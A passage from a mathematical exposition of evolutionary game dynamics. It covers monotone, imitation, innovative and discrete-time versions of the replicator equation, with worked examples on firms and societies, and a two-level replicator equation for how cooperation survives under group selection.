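Now suppose all the types present are equally fit. By monotonicity, they all grow at the same rate $m$. Absent types contribute nothing to $\sum_i x_i g_i$, and the shares of the types present add up to 1, so the sum equals $m$. But the sum is zero, so $m = 0$ and no share changes.

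The proof uses only the ranking of the fitnesses, so the rest points don't depend on how large the gaps are or how growth responds to them. For example, the three kinds of firm in separate niches, with $c = 6$, have the same seven rest points under every monotone dynamic. The rest points are also the same whether growth follows a firm's profit or the logarithm of its profit, since both rank the kinds of firm in the same order.

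Payoff-positive dynamics have the same rest points for a slightly different reason. At rest, no type present is growing, so none is fitter than average. If none is above the average, none can be below it, so all the types present are equally fit. Conversely, if they are equally fit, none is above average, so none grows. The changes in the shares add up to zero, so none shrinks either.

Friedman showed that parts of the folk theorem, including the result that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, also hold for large classes of dynamics.

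This result takes the fitness functions as given. Two historians who agree on everything about imitation will still predict different equilibria if they disagree about how quickly the profits of trade fall as more societies take part.

### Imitation rules that meet the conditions

Many ways of copying lead to monotone dynamics. The three imitation rules that produce the replicator equation all have switching rates that are linear in payoff. Suppose instead that members become more likely to copy someone at random as their own payoff falls, or more likely to copy the person they meet as that person's payoff rises, in any smooth pattern. The growth rate is then

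$$g_i = \varphi(f_i) - \sum_j x_j\,\varphi(f_j)$$

for some increasing function $\varphi$. The sum is the same for every type, so a fitter type always grows faster.

If members compare their payoff with another member's, type $i$'s growth rate is $\sum_j x_j\,\psi(f_i - f_j)$, where $\psi$ is the net rate of switching towards type $i$ per encounter. If $\psi$ is increasing, every term is larger for a type with a higher payoff, so that type grows faster and the dynamic is monotone. The dynamic is still monotone when members misjudge payoffs, as long as they choose the better type more often as its lead grows.

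Members may also keep looking at others until they find one worth copying. If they accept a member of type $i$ with a weight $w(f_i)$ that rises with fitness, type $i$ grows at rate $w(f_i)/\bar w - 1$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight in the population. With $w(f_i) = f_i$, this is Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation. With an exponential weight, members almost always copy the fittest type they can find. All these smooth rules satisfy Sandholm's condition that if type $j$ is fitter than type $i$, the net flow of imitators from any type $k$ to $j$ must exceed the net flow from $k$ to $i$.

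Suppose three kinds of firm have shares of 30%, 30% and 40% and fitnesses of 10, 4 and 1, so mean fitness is 4.6. Their shares grow at the following rates.

| Rule | Fitness 10 | Fitness 4 | Fitness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 5.4 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Copy anyone better off | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Repeated search, weight $f$ | 1.17 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| Repeated search, weight $e^{f}$ | 2.32 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

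Each rule has its own unit of time, so only the order and signs of the growth rates within a row are meaningful. The order is the same in every row, but the middle type gains share under the second rule and loses it under the others. If everyone copies anyone better off with the same probability, a type grows when types with lower payoffs make up more of the population than types with higher payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe this as a comparison with the median instead of the mean. This rule is monotone for the types present but not payoff positive. Its growth rates jump when two types swap ranks, but the proof above still works because it doesn't require growth rates to vary smoothly.

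### Rules that let absent types appear

Instead of copying others, members of a population can try something that nobody around them does. The factor $x_i$ then no longer prevents absent types from appearing. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such dynamics innovative.

Under the *best response dynamic*, groups that reconsider their type switch to whichever type would currently earn most, even if no group has that type yet. If all groups are traders, raiding pays best, so every group that reconsiders becomes a raider. The share of raiders reaches one third after about 0.4 of the average time between a group's reconsiderations, then stops changing.

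The best response dynamic requires members to know what every type would earn. The *Smith dynamic*, first devised for drivers choosing routes, requires them to know less. A member picks a type at random from the list of all types and, if that type has a higher payoff than their own, switches to it with a probability proportional to the gain. The rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. No one leaves a type with the highest payoff for one with a lower payoff, and as long as some members earn less than the highest payoff, some of them switch to the types that earn it. The population can therefore be at rest only if every member already earns the highest payoff available.

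In the *Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic*, members switch to a randomly picked type at a rate proportional to its excess payoff, if that is positive:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = [f_i - \bar f]_+ - x_i \sum_j\, [f_j - \bar f]_+ .$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. A state is a Nash equilibrium if no type is fitter than average, and in that case the types' shares stay constant. If some type is fitter than average, the sum is positive, and any type present that earns no more than the average loses share. John Nash used a discrete-time version of this dynamic to prove that every game has an equilibrium. Sandholm considers the dynamic less satisfactory for describing simple agents because they would need to know the average payoff.

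Some states are rest points under imitation only because a better type is missing. These are not rest points under any of the three dynamics, but every interior equilibrium still is, because an interior equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium. So all types can coexist at constant shares under these dynamics exactly when they can under any monotone one. Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer find the same division in a broad family that contains both the replicator and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. The rest points of each dynamic in that family are either those of the replicator equation or exactly the Nash equilibria.

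Even a little independent search removes the extra rest points. Suppose groups compare payoffs as in the imitation rule behind the replicator equation, but 1% of them pick from the list of possible types instead of looking at an existing group. A population that starts with no raiders then reaches 10% raiders after about 280 years. If every group picked from the list, this would take about 13 years. A population of imitators that occasionally experiment can therefore spend centuries near a state that is not a rest point.

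### Errors and mutation

People who search for the best type may also get it wrong. In the *logit dynamic*, members who reconsider choose type $i$ with a probability that rises with its fitness but is never zero:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{e^{f_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\eta}} - x_i .$$

The number $\eta$ measures how noisy the choices are. Unlike in monotone dynamics, absent types can appear here, and a rare type can gain share even when it is less fit, because some members choose it by mistake and few members are of that type and could switch away.

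The errors move even interior equilibria. When one third of the groups are raiders, raiders and traders are equally fit, so half of all reconsidering groups choose raiding and the raiders' share rises. With $\eta = 0.5$ it settles at 40%, where raiders are less fit than traders. With $\eta = 0.1$ it settles at about 35%. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the rest points approach Nash equilibria.

Larger errors can also change the number of rest points. The Stag Hunt has three rest points when $\eta$ is below about 0.32: one near all hare, one near all stag, and one in between. Above that value, only the one near all stag remains. Enough hunters choose stag by mistake to make stag worthwhile for others, so a population of hare hunters cannot last.

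*Mutation*, in which members change type regardless of payoff, has a similar effect. When two kinds of society grow at 3% and 2% a year whatever their shares, selection alone drives the slower kind's share to zero. But if one society in 10,000 of each kind turns into the other kind every year, the slower kind settles at about 1% of the population, which is roughly the conversion rate divided by the difference in growth rates, $0.0001/0.01$. So two institutions that have long coexisted may not be equally successful if people sometimes abandon the better one for reasons unrelated to its success.

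### Comparing single outcomes

The imitation rules above compare average payoffs, but someone deciding whom to copy may see only one result. A government might see how a neighbour's reform fared in one crisis, or a firm might see a rival's profit in one year. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies a rule under which a member looks at one other member's latest payoff and switches if it is higher than their own. Absent types still stay absent, but growth rates no longer follow the ranking of average payoffs.

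In one of Loginov's examples, type 1 earns 10 when it meets its own kind and nothing when it meets type 2, while type 2 always earns 3. If $x$ is the share of type 1, the two types have equal average payoffs at $x = 0.3$. A member of type 2 who looks at a member of type 1 sees a better result with probability $x$, namely when that member has just met its own kind. A member of type 1 who looks at type 2 sees a better result with probability $1 - x$. The net flow gives

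$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2x-1),$$

so the interior rest point is at $x = 0.5$. At $x = 0.4$, type 1 earns 4 on average against 3 for type 2, but its share falls because most of its members have just earned nothing. If the payoff of 10 rose to 100, average payoffs would be equal at $x = 0.03$, but the rest point would remain at 0.5.

The same calculation for raiders and traders gives $dx/dt = x(1-x)(1-2x)$. Raiders now settle at one half instead of one third. At one half, raiders earn 0 on average and traders earn 0.5 on average. But half of the raiders have just won 2, more than any trader earns, and traders who see such a win become raiders. Members keep switching in both directions in equal numbers.

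The problem arises when imitators ignore how much two single outcomes differ. If they switch with a probability proportional to that difference, the luck in single encounters averages out and the dynamics again follow the replicator equation. Loginov shows that this also happens, up to a constant change of speed, when the game has only two possible payoffs, because any two different payoffs then differ by the same amount. For societies, it therefore matters what imitators see. A rule that is monotone in long-run averages can have quite different rest points when people apply it to one good or bad decade.

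### Combining traits from several models

*Mentors and Recombinators* (Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues, 2023) models types as combinations of traits. With probability $1-r$, a new member copies every trait from one mentor, as in the replicator equation. With probability $r$, it takes each trait from a separately chosen mentor. For example, a new firm may copy one company's governance, another's branding and a third's marketing. Successful members are more likely to become mentors.

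Neither faithful copying nor monotonicity holds here. A type's share can grow because other types carry its traits, even if the type itself does badly. A type with no members can also appear if each of its traits exists somewhere in the population.

Suppose firms have either central or local management and make either standard or custom products. Firms earn 3 if they combine central management with standard products or local management with custom ones, and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and every new firm copies its two traits separately ($r = 1$), the shares stay the same, although some types earn three times as much as others. Each *trait* earns 2 on average, because half of the firms with it earn 3 and half earn 1. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that at a rest point reached by such a process, all surviving traits earn the same while the surviving types may not.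 The equal mix in this example is unstable, since a small lead for central management favours standard products, which in turn favour central management.

Recombination can also stop a better type from spreading. Suppose all existing firms earn 2. A new kind of firm combines new forms of governance and marketing and earns 3, but a firm with only one of the two innovations earns 1. The new kind would take over under the replicator equation. When new firms combine traits, only a fraction $1-r$ of those that learn from the new kind copy it whole, so it can spread as a package only if $3(1-r)$ exceeds 2. With $r = \tfrac12$ it dies out, because too many of its imitators adopt only one of the innovations. The old firms then form a stable population even though an absent type would earn more, which is impossible under any monotone dynamic with smoothly varying growth rates.

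## Which stability results carry over to other monotone dynamics?

Two dynamics with the same rest points can differ in which of those points attract a population. The folk theorem limits how much they can differ, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that it holds for monotone dynamics as well as for the replicator equation. But the theorem does not determine which mixed equilibria are stable.

### Why smooth rules agree near an equilibrium

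Cressman (1997) showed in *Local stability of smooth selection dynamics for normal form games* that, near an interior equilibrium, every smooth monotone dynamic is approximately the replicator equation run at a different speed. This settles most of the question of which stability results carry over.

To see why, shift the shares slightly away from the equilibrium. The fitness difference $f_i - f_j$ and the growth difference $g_i - g_j$ are both zero at the equilibrium, and both are approximately linear in a small shift. Monotonicity makes their signs agree for every shift, and two linear functions can only do that if one is a multiple of the other. So $g_i - g_j \approx c_{ij}(f_i - f_j)$ for some number $c_{ij} \ge 0$. The differences must also add up, since $(g_1 - g_2) + (g_2 - g_3) = g_1 - g_3$, and the same is true of the fitnesses. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, this forces all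 the $c_{ij}$ to be the same number $c$, which gives

$$g_i \approx c\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are therefore $c$ times those of the replicator equation. If $c$ is positive, any deviation that shrinks under the replicator equation also shrinks under the other rule.

Raiders and traders provide a check. Suppose members copy the person they meet at a rate that grows exponentially with that person's payoff, so that

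$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left(e^{2-4x} - e^{1-x}\right).$$

At $x = 1/3$ both types earn $2/3$, so the factor $c$ is $e^{2/3} \approx 1.95$. The slope of the right-hand side is $\tfrac29 \cdot (-3) \cdot e^{2/3} \approx -1.30$, compared with $-0.67$ under the replicator equation, so the sign is the same.

For absent types, only the sign of the invasion rate carries over. Under the exponential rule, traders invade an all-raider population at a rate of about 0.9 instead of 2, and raiders invade an all-trader population at about 4.7 instead of 1, so raiders become the faster invaders. This change doesn't affect stability with two types, but it matters when a population keeps passing close to states in which some types are rare.

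A *regular* ESS, a slightly stronger condition than an ESS, is asymptotically stable under every smooth monotone dynamic for which $c$ is not zero. In a regular ESS, every absent type must earn strictly less than the types present, and when the mix of the types present shifts, the shifted mix must fall behind at a rate proportional to the size of the shift. The proof, as Sandholm presents it, treats the two groups separately. Types absent at equilibrium shrink because they earn less, and the types present return to their equilibrium mix because the dynamic's linear approximation is a multiple of the replicator equation's.

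The condition on $c$ excludes rules that barely respond to small payoff differences. If raiders and traders switched at a rate proportional to the cube of the payoff difference, $c$ would be zero and the linear approximation would not show whether the equilibrium is stable. The population would still return to one third, because with two types the direction of change depends only on which type is fitter. But it would return more and more slowly, as with the cubic payoff earlier.

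Cressman's argument also covers equilibria that are not evolutionarily stable, as long as the linear approximation determines whether they are stable under the dynamic. For example, the Rock–Paper–Scissors equilibrium with 14/27 rock is not an ESS, but small deviations from it die out under the replicator equation and therefore under every smooth monotone dynamic with $c > 0$.

Sandholm shows that regular ESSs are also asymptotically stable under the best response, Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which, unlike copying, let members adopt types that nobody around them uses. These dynamics are not smooth, so the proof cannot use linear approximations. Sandholm instead constructs, for each one, a quantity that falls until the population reaches the equilibrium. If the population starts close to a regular ESS, a modeller can therefore probably predict that outcome without knowing how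 people revise their choices.

### Same paths, different speeds

An aggregate monotone dynamic differs from the replicator equation only in its speed. In a single population, the speed factor is the same for all types, so the population follows the same path as under the replicator equation. All results that depend only on the paths, including global convergence, therefore carry over.

With two populations, each has its own speed factor, and the paths can change. Suppose firms can cut corners or comply, and inspectors can be strict or lax. A firm wins an encounter if it cuts corners under a lax inspector or complies under a strict one. Otherwise the inspector wins. The winner earns 2.5 and the loser 1.5. Let $x$ be the share of firms that cut corners and $y$ the share of inspectors that are strict. Under the replicator equation, the product $P = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant, so the populations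 circle the equilibrium at $x = y = 1/2$.

Now use Maynard Smith's version of the equation, which divides each population's growth rates by that population's own mean payoff. With $s = \tfrac12(2x-1)(2y-1)$, inspectors earn $2+s$ on average and firms $2-s$, and

$$\frac{d \ln P}{dt} = \frac{2s}{2-s} - \frac{2s}{2+s} = \frac{4s^2}{4-s^2}.$$

This is never negative, so $P$ rises and the populations spiral in to the equilibrium. Whichever side is losing has the lower mean payoff and so adjusts faster, which damps the cycle. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic games like this one, the equilibrium becomes stable once each imitator observes two others instead of one, and that Maynard Smith's version is the limit as the number of observations grows.

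Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, start from the finding that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under aggregate monotone dynamics. They look instead for stable *faces* of the state space, meaning sets of types that the population approaches without necessarily settling on one mix. Every stable face contains a set of Nash equilibria that persists when payoffs change slightly.

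### Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal wins and losses

When the replicator equation produces closed loops around an equilibrium, the linear approximation has purely imaginary eigenvalues. Multiplying them by $c$ leaves them purely imaginary, so the linear approximation can't show whether the loops stay closed under another monotone dynamic. That depends on the shape of the rule.

Let a win pay 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0, and let growth rates be $g_i = \varphi(f_i) - \sum_j x_j \varphi(f_j)$, as they are when the rate of copying depends on one person's payoff. Suppose each share swings by an amount $r$ on either side of one third. For small $r$, averaging over a circuit gives

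$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx -\frac{3}{8}\,\varphi''(0)\,r^3.$$

The population spirals in if $\varphi$ is convex, like $e^f$, and spirals out if $\varphi$ is concave, like $-e^{-f}$. Both are plausible, since a convex $\varphi$ describes members who are drawn to success and a concave one describes members who are quick to abandon a type that does badly. If members instead compare their own payoff with another's, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a conserved quantity exists for three types, which keeps the loops closed.

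The difference would be hard to observe. Under the rule $e^f$, swings of 10 percentage points take roughly 40,000 years, or 37 circuits, to shrink to 5 points on the time scale of the earlier examples.

### Locally stable, but not from everywhere

Under the replicator equation with linear payoffs, an interior evolutionarily stable equilibrium attracts every population in which all types are present. Under other monotone dynamics, it may attract only populations that start nearby.

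In the rock-paper-scissors game where a win pays 2 and a loss $-1$, the equal mix is an ESS. Suppose that members abandon their type at the rate $e^{-f}$, so $\varphi(f) = -e^{-f}$. By Cressman's result, the equal mix still attracts nearby populations. But in a population that is almost all rock, paper grows at rate $\varphi(2) - \varphi(0) \approx 0.86$ while scissors shrink at rate $\varphi(0) - \varphi(-1) \approx 1.72$. Because a rare type shrinks faster when it loses to the common type than it grows when it wins, a population that starts close enough to the boundary spirals outwards, coming ever closer to losing each type in turn. At least one closed loop lies between this outer region and the region attracted to the equal mix.

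Viossat (2011) explains in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* that, in general, the cycle along the boundary attracts nearby populations if $\varphi(\text{tie})$ exceeds the average of $\varphi(\text{win})$ and $\varphi(\text{loss})$. In the replicator equation, the comparison uses the payoffs themselves. A concave $\varphi$ gives losses more weight, which can reverse the result.

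Even with the same three kinds of group, the same payoffs and the same way of copying, one region could keep all three kinds while another came close to losing each in turn. The first region would recover from a small disturbance, but a large one could make it behave like the second.

The logarithmic function that proves global convergence for the replicator equation offers no help here, and Sandholm noted in 2010 that nobody knew how to generalise it to other copying rules. There is, however, a class of games in which global convergence does carry over. In a *potential game*, a single function $V(x)$ has slopes equal to the types' fitnesses. Under any monotone dynamic,

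$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_i x_i f_i g_i = \frac12 \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\,(f_i - f_j)(g_i - g_j) \ge 0,$$

because the two differences in each term have the same sign. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) uses this kind of argument to prove that, for a broad class of imitation dynamics, every population approaches the Nash equilibria of the game restricted to the types present at the start.

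The firms in separate niches play a potential game, with $V = \sum_i (r_i x_i - c\,x_i^2/2)$, where $c$ is again the strength of competition within a niche. Since $V$ has a single peak, the market settles at shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when $c = 6$ under any of these rules. Coexistence is therefore a safer prediction when types occupy separate niches than when each type beats another in a circle. Partnership games are also potential games.

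Even with two types, global behaviour can depend on the imitation rule if the types alter the environment that determines their payoffs. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) studies a system in which the rule does not move the interior rest point but can change the dynamics far from it. In a constant environment, the same rules make no qualitative difference.

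### Types that only a mixture beats

A type is *strictly dominated* if some other type, or some mixture of types, earns more in every population state. If a single type dominates it, every monotone dynamic eliminates it, because its share keeps shrinking relative to the dominant type's. If only a mixture dominates it, a monotone dynamic may not eliminate it, because monotonicity guarantees that higher-earning types grow faster but doesn't guarantee the same for mixtures.

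The missing condition is *convex monotonicity*. Whenever a mixture $y$ earns more than type $i$, the average growth rate of the types in the mixture must exceed that of type $i$:

$$f_i < \sum_j y_j f_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_i < \sum_j y_j g_j .$$

The weighted product of the mixture's shares then grows relative to $x_i$, as in the exclusion principle, so type $i$ dies out. For rules based on a function $\varphi$, the condition holds exactly when $\varphi$ is convex. Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull proved in 1996 that convex monotone dynamics also remove types that become dominated only after others have died out.

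They also showed how a dominated type can survive when $\varphi$ is not convex. Their example adds a fourth type to the rock-paper-scissors game in which a win earns 2 and a loss earns $-1$. The fourth type earns 0.1 against each of the other three and nothing against itself, while each of the others earns 1 against it. An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 1/3 against any of those three and 1 against the fourth, so it always earns more than the fourth type, which dies out under the replicator equation.

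Under the rule $\varphi(f) = -e^{-f}$, populations that start near the boundary cycle outwards as before and spend longer and longer periods dominated by one of the three original types. When nearly everyone plays rock, rock earns almost nothing and the fourth type does slightly better, so it grows to about 9% of the population. The same happens when nearly everyone plays paper or scissors. The fourth type survives because the population is almost always far from the equal mix of the three original types that would drive it out.

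Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, compares these rules to attitudes to risk. Convex rules favour a mixture containing a big winner and a big loser, which is like a gamble, over steady returns, and concave rules do the opposite. Viossat proves the corresponding result for concave rules: if a single type dominates a mixture, at least one type in the mixture dies out. Within this family, only linear rules, which give the replicator equation, guarantee both kinds of elimination. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that when members compare payoffs in pairs, dominated types can survive under essentially every nonlinear rule.

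A historian therefore can't conclude that an institution is about to disappear just because it always does worse than some combination of its rivals.

### Questions left open in 2003

Hofbauer and Sigmund listed two open problems about copying rules. The first is whether an interior ESS attracts every population with all types present when $\varphi$ is convex. It does for three types, but the problem still seems to be open for four or more. Every nonconvex $\varphi$ has counterexamples. The second is whether rules based on comparing payoffs in pairs always have a conserved quantity in zero-sum games. They do for three types, but it is unclear whether anyone has settled the general case.

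Their conjecture about two populations is that an isolated mixed equilibrium is stable only if no joint deviation benefits both sides. A recent theorem by So and Ma is similar, but it does not settle the conjecture because it assumes stability under a range of adjustment processes, while the conjecture assumes stability only under the replicator equation.

### When the population moves in steps

If everyone reconsiders simultaneously, at intervals of $\delta$, the rest points don't change, but the population can overshoot them, as in the earlier Rock–Paper–Scissors example. How much it overshoots depends on how one converts the replicator equation into discrete steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three ways to do this.

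In the *biological* version, each type produces offspring once per generation, which multiplies its share by $(1+\delta f_i)/(1+\delta \bar f)$. In the *imitation* version, members compare payoffs in pairs as before, which multiplies each type's share by $1 + \delta(f_i - \bar f)$. The *exponential* version, which comes from the theory of learning algorithms, multiplies each share by $e^{\delta f_i}$ and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. All three approach the replicator equation as $\delta$ goes to zero.

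For raiders and traders, one step of the imitation or exponential version multiplies a small deviation from $x = 1/3$ by $1 - \tfrac23\delta$. When $\delta$ exceeds 3, this factor is below $-1$, so the population overshoots the equilibrium and ends up further from it than it started. In the biological version, with payoffs shifted so that none is negative and each type earns zero against itself, the factor is $1/(1+\tfrac23\delta)$, which is always between 0 and 1, so the population never overshoots.

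| Version | Equilibrium with one third raiders | Larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Stable for every step size | Always converges |
| Imitation | Stable up to $\delta = 3$ | Shares could leave the range from 0 to 1 |
| Exponential | Stable up to $\delta = 3$ | Cycles, then chaos |

With the exponential version and a step of 4, the raiders' share alternates between about 62% and 5%, and the average is still one third. As the step gets slightly longer, the cycle's length doubles to four steps, then eight, and so on. At $\delta = 7$, a share of 5.0% rises to 95.3%, falls to 0.005% and then rises to 4.7%. If a share rises in the first step and is below its starting value after the third, as it does here, the system is chaotic in the sense of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of the resulting paths come arbitrarily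 close and move apart again infinitely often. This alone does not show that most starting points lead to such behaviour.

In the imitation version, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos find that the equilibrium can lose stability only if it lies between one third and two thirds, and they prove that long enough steps lead to chaos whenever it lies between about 44% and 56%. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games*, give an example with an ESS at 45.1%, where populations starting at 45.0% and 45.2% both fluctuate chaotically, although the continuous equation would take them to the ESS. The exponential version becomes chaotic for large enough steps wherever the equilibrium lies, except at exactly one half, where it only alternates between two values.

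Small changes to the imitation rule can produce chaos even where the equilibrium's location would otherwise prevent it. In *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) prove that for every two-type game with a stable mixed equilibrium of the Hawk–Dove kind, a modified version of the pairwise rule produces chaos once the steps are long enough. They also construct chaotic rules in which members choose from the full list of types instead of copying, so chaos can occur without imitation too.

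When the imitation version cycles instead of converging, the two types have equal average payoffs over a full cycle, if each step is weighted by the probability that two random members are of different types. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021) show this in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable*. They use the same weights to extend the definition of an ESS to cycles, and prove that every asymptotically stable cycle satisfies the extended definition.

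In the example, a step of 3 means that all groups wait three centuries and then act at once on payoff differences of a percentage point or so a year. Societies that revise their institutions at different times are much closer to the continuous equation. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026), which proves chaos for the exponential version in a choice between two roads, points out that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the step by it. If the payoffs in the example were a hundred times larger, the equilibrium would become unstable at steps of three years. Overshooting is therefore a more serious concern for firms that all react to the same annual figures than for slowly changing societies.

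The biological version loses most of its advantage when there are more than two types. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with a win of 2 and a loss of $-1$, the equal mix is stable in that version only if generations are shorter than 50 years, compared with about 43 years in the imitation and exponential versions.

Dominated types can also survive in the biological version. A type's growth over many generations depends on the logarithm of its growth factor, $\ln(1+\delta f_i)$, which is a concave function of its payoff. Viossat uses this to explain an example that Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer published in 1992, in which a type survives although a mixture dominates it. In the exponential version, the logarithm is linear in payoff, so every dominated type dies out, even if the remaining shares fluctuate chaotically.

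## What happens when individuals compete inside the competing groups?

In Cooney's model, a group's composition changes because its members also compete with each other. *Cooperators* benefit their group at a disadvantage to themselves, while *defectors* share the benefit without contributing. Defectors therefore gain share within each group, but groups with many cooperators copy themselves faster. An equilibrium is now a distribution of groups over all possible compositions, and it can stay the same while individual groups change.

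### The two-level replicator equation

Shishi Luo proposed the equation in 2014 for a simple case in which defectors have a constant advantage, and later analysed it with Jonathan Mattingly. Cooney extended it to payoffs from games. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022) proves most of the general results below.

Let $x$ be the fraction of cooperators in a group and $u(t,x)$ the density of groups with that composition at time $t$. The area under $u$ between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, is the share of groups with 60% to 70% cooperators. Let $\pi(x)$ be the defectors' payoff minus the cooperators' payoff inside such a group. The group's composition then follows the ordinary replicator equation for two types:

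$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x(1-x)\,\pi(x).$$

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn more whatever the others do, so $\pi(x)$ is always positive and every group drifts towards all defectors.

The drift carries groups down past the composition $x$ at the rate $x(1-x)\pi(x)u$. A narrow band of compositions gains the groups that drift in from above and loses those that drift out below, so the density there changes by the slope of this rate. Meanwhile, groups copy themselves and replace one another as before, at a rate that rises with $G(x)$, usually the average payoff of their members. Adding the two effects gives

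$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[x(1-x)\,\pi(x)\,u\bigr] + \lambda\,u\,\bigl[G(x) - \bar G\bigr],$$

where $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over all groups. The number $\lambda$ combines how often groups copy themselves, relative to individuals, with how strongly payoffs matter at each level.

Take the case $\pi = 1$, $G = x$ and $\lambda = 4$, with one unit again standing for one percentage point of growth a year and time measured in centuries. Defectors outgrow cooperators by one point a year inside every group, and all-cooperator groups outgrow all-defector groups by four. If the groups start out evenly spread over all compositions, the population settles at the density

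$$u(x) = 3x^2,$$

in which the average group has 75% cooperators. To check that this is an equilibrium, put it into the equation. The drift term is the derivative of $3x^3(1-x)$, which is $9x^2 - 12x^3$. The copying term is $4 \cdot 3x^2(x - \tfrac34) = 12x^3 - 9x^2$, so the two cancel at every $x$.

The groups keep changing. A group with 90% cooperators loses them at a rate of 9 percentage points a century. The distribution of groups stays the same because groups with more than 75% cooperators make copies faster than other groups' copies replace them, which offsets this loss.

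### How strong must competition between groups be?

The fate of cooperation depends on the groups that have almost no defectors. In such a group, the defectors' share $y = 1-x$ grows exponentially at the rate $\pi(1)$. A group that still has less than 1% defectors at time $t$ must therefore descend from one whose initial share of defectors was less than about $0.01\,e^{-\pi(1)t}$.

How many groups qualify depends on the starting distribution near full cooperation. Suppose that, for small $y$, the fraction of groups that start with a defector share below $y$ is proportional to $y^\theta$. Then $\theta$ is the *Hölder exponent* of the distribution near $x = 1$. The exponent is 1 when groups are spread evenly over all compositions, and a higher $\theta$ means fewer groups start with almost all cooperators.

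The number of starting groups that qualify shrinks like $e^{-\theta\pi(1)t}$. Their lines of descent have meanwhile copied themselves at a rate close to $\lambda G(1)$, so the number of nearly all-cooperator groups grows at the rate $\lambda G(1) - \theta\pi(1)$. (This leaves out replacement by other groups' copies, which hits all groups equally.) All-defector groups grow at $\lambda G(0)$. Cooperation survives if the first rate is higher, that is, if

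$$\lambda > \lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,\pi(1)}{G(1) - G(0)}.$$

Above this threshold, the steady population as a whole must grow at the same rate as its nearly all-cooperator groups, so $\lambda\bar G = \lambda G(1) - \theta\pi(1)$, or

$$\bar G = G(1) - \frac{\theta\,\pi(1)}{\lambda}.$$

In the example the threshold is 1, and above it the average share of cooperators is $1 - 1/\lambda$, which is 50% at $\lambda = 2$, 75% at $\lambda = 4$ and 95% at $\lambda = 20$. Cooney and Mori prove that the population ends up with only defectors below the threshold, and above it converges to the steady distribution that has the same $\theta$ as the population. The values of $G$ and $\pi$ for mixed groups affect the shape of that distribution but not the threshold.

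The condition is hard to meet. When $\theta = 1$, it requires all-cooperator groups to outgrow all-defector groups by more than defectors outgrow cooperators in a nearly all-cooperator group. If defectors in such a group grow five percentage points a year faster than cooperators, the ratio of all-cooperator groups to all-defector groups must double at least once every 14 years.

### The lasting effect of the starting distribution

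Under the ordinary replicator equation, a single population at a stable interior equilibrium returns to it after a small disturbance. Under the two-level equation, the starting distribution has a lasting effect because its value of $\theta$ never changes. Near full cooperation, the drift multiplies every group's small defector share by the same factor, and copying multiplies the number of these groups by a common factor, so the distribution keeps thinning out in the same way as it approaches full cooperation. The example with $\lambda = 4$ has a different steady state for each $\theta$. The second column assumes the starting density $\theta(1-x)^{\theta-1}$.

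| $\theta$ | Groups that start with over 99% cooperators | Steady density | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | $3x^2$ | 75% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $6x(1-x)$ | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | $3(1-x)^2$ | 25% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | All groups have only defectors | 0% |

Two extreme starting points show why rare groups matter. Since copies are exact and cooperators decline in every mixed group, no group can become more cooperative than the most cooperative group at the start. If all groups start with 40% to 60% cooperators, $\theta$ is infinite and defectors win however strong the competition between groups is. But no defector ever appears in an all-cooperator group or its copies, so if even one group in a million starts with only cooperators, such groups keep growing at rate $\lambda G(1)$ and eventually take over, however weak the competition between groups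 is.

Some starting distributions thin out too irregularly for a single $\theta$ to describe them. Cooney and Mori show that the threshold for these distributions depends on the smaller of two exponents that bound the irregular behaviour. Above the threshold, cooperation never dies out for good, but the population does not settle at a steady distribution if the two exponents differ.

Nobody could measure $\theta$ for real societies, because it depends on groups that are arbitrarily close to full cooperation. Among 200 societies spread evenly over all compositions, the most cooperative one would have about 0.5% defectors. With $\pi = 1$, it and all its copies would be half defectors after about 530 years. Cooperation would then decline even with $\lambda = 4$, unless something else kept producing highly cooperative groups. The steady states therefore show what helps or hurts cooperation better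 than they predict how much of it there will be.

### Why mixed groups cannot raise the average

The formula for $\bar G$ implies that the average group growth rate can approach $G(1)$ but never reach it, even if some mixed groups do better than all-cooperator groups. Such groups exist in Prisoner's Dilemmas where a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators do.

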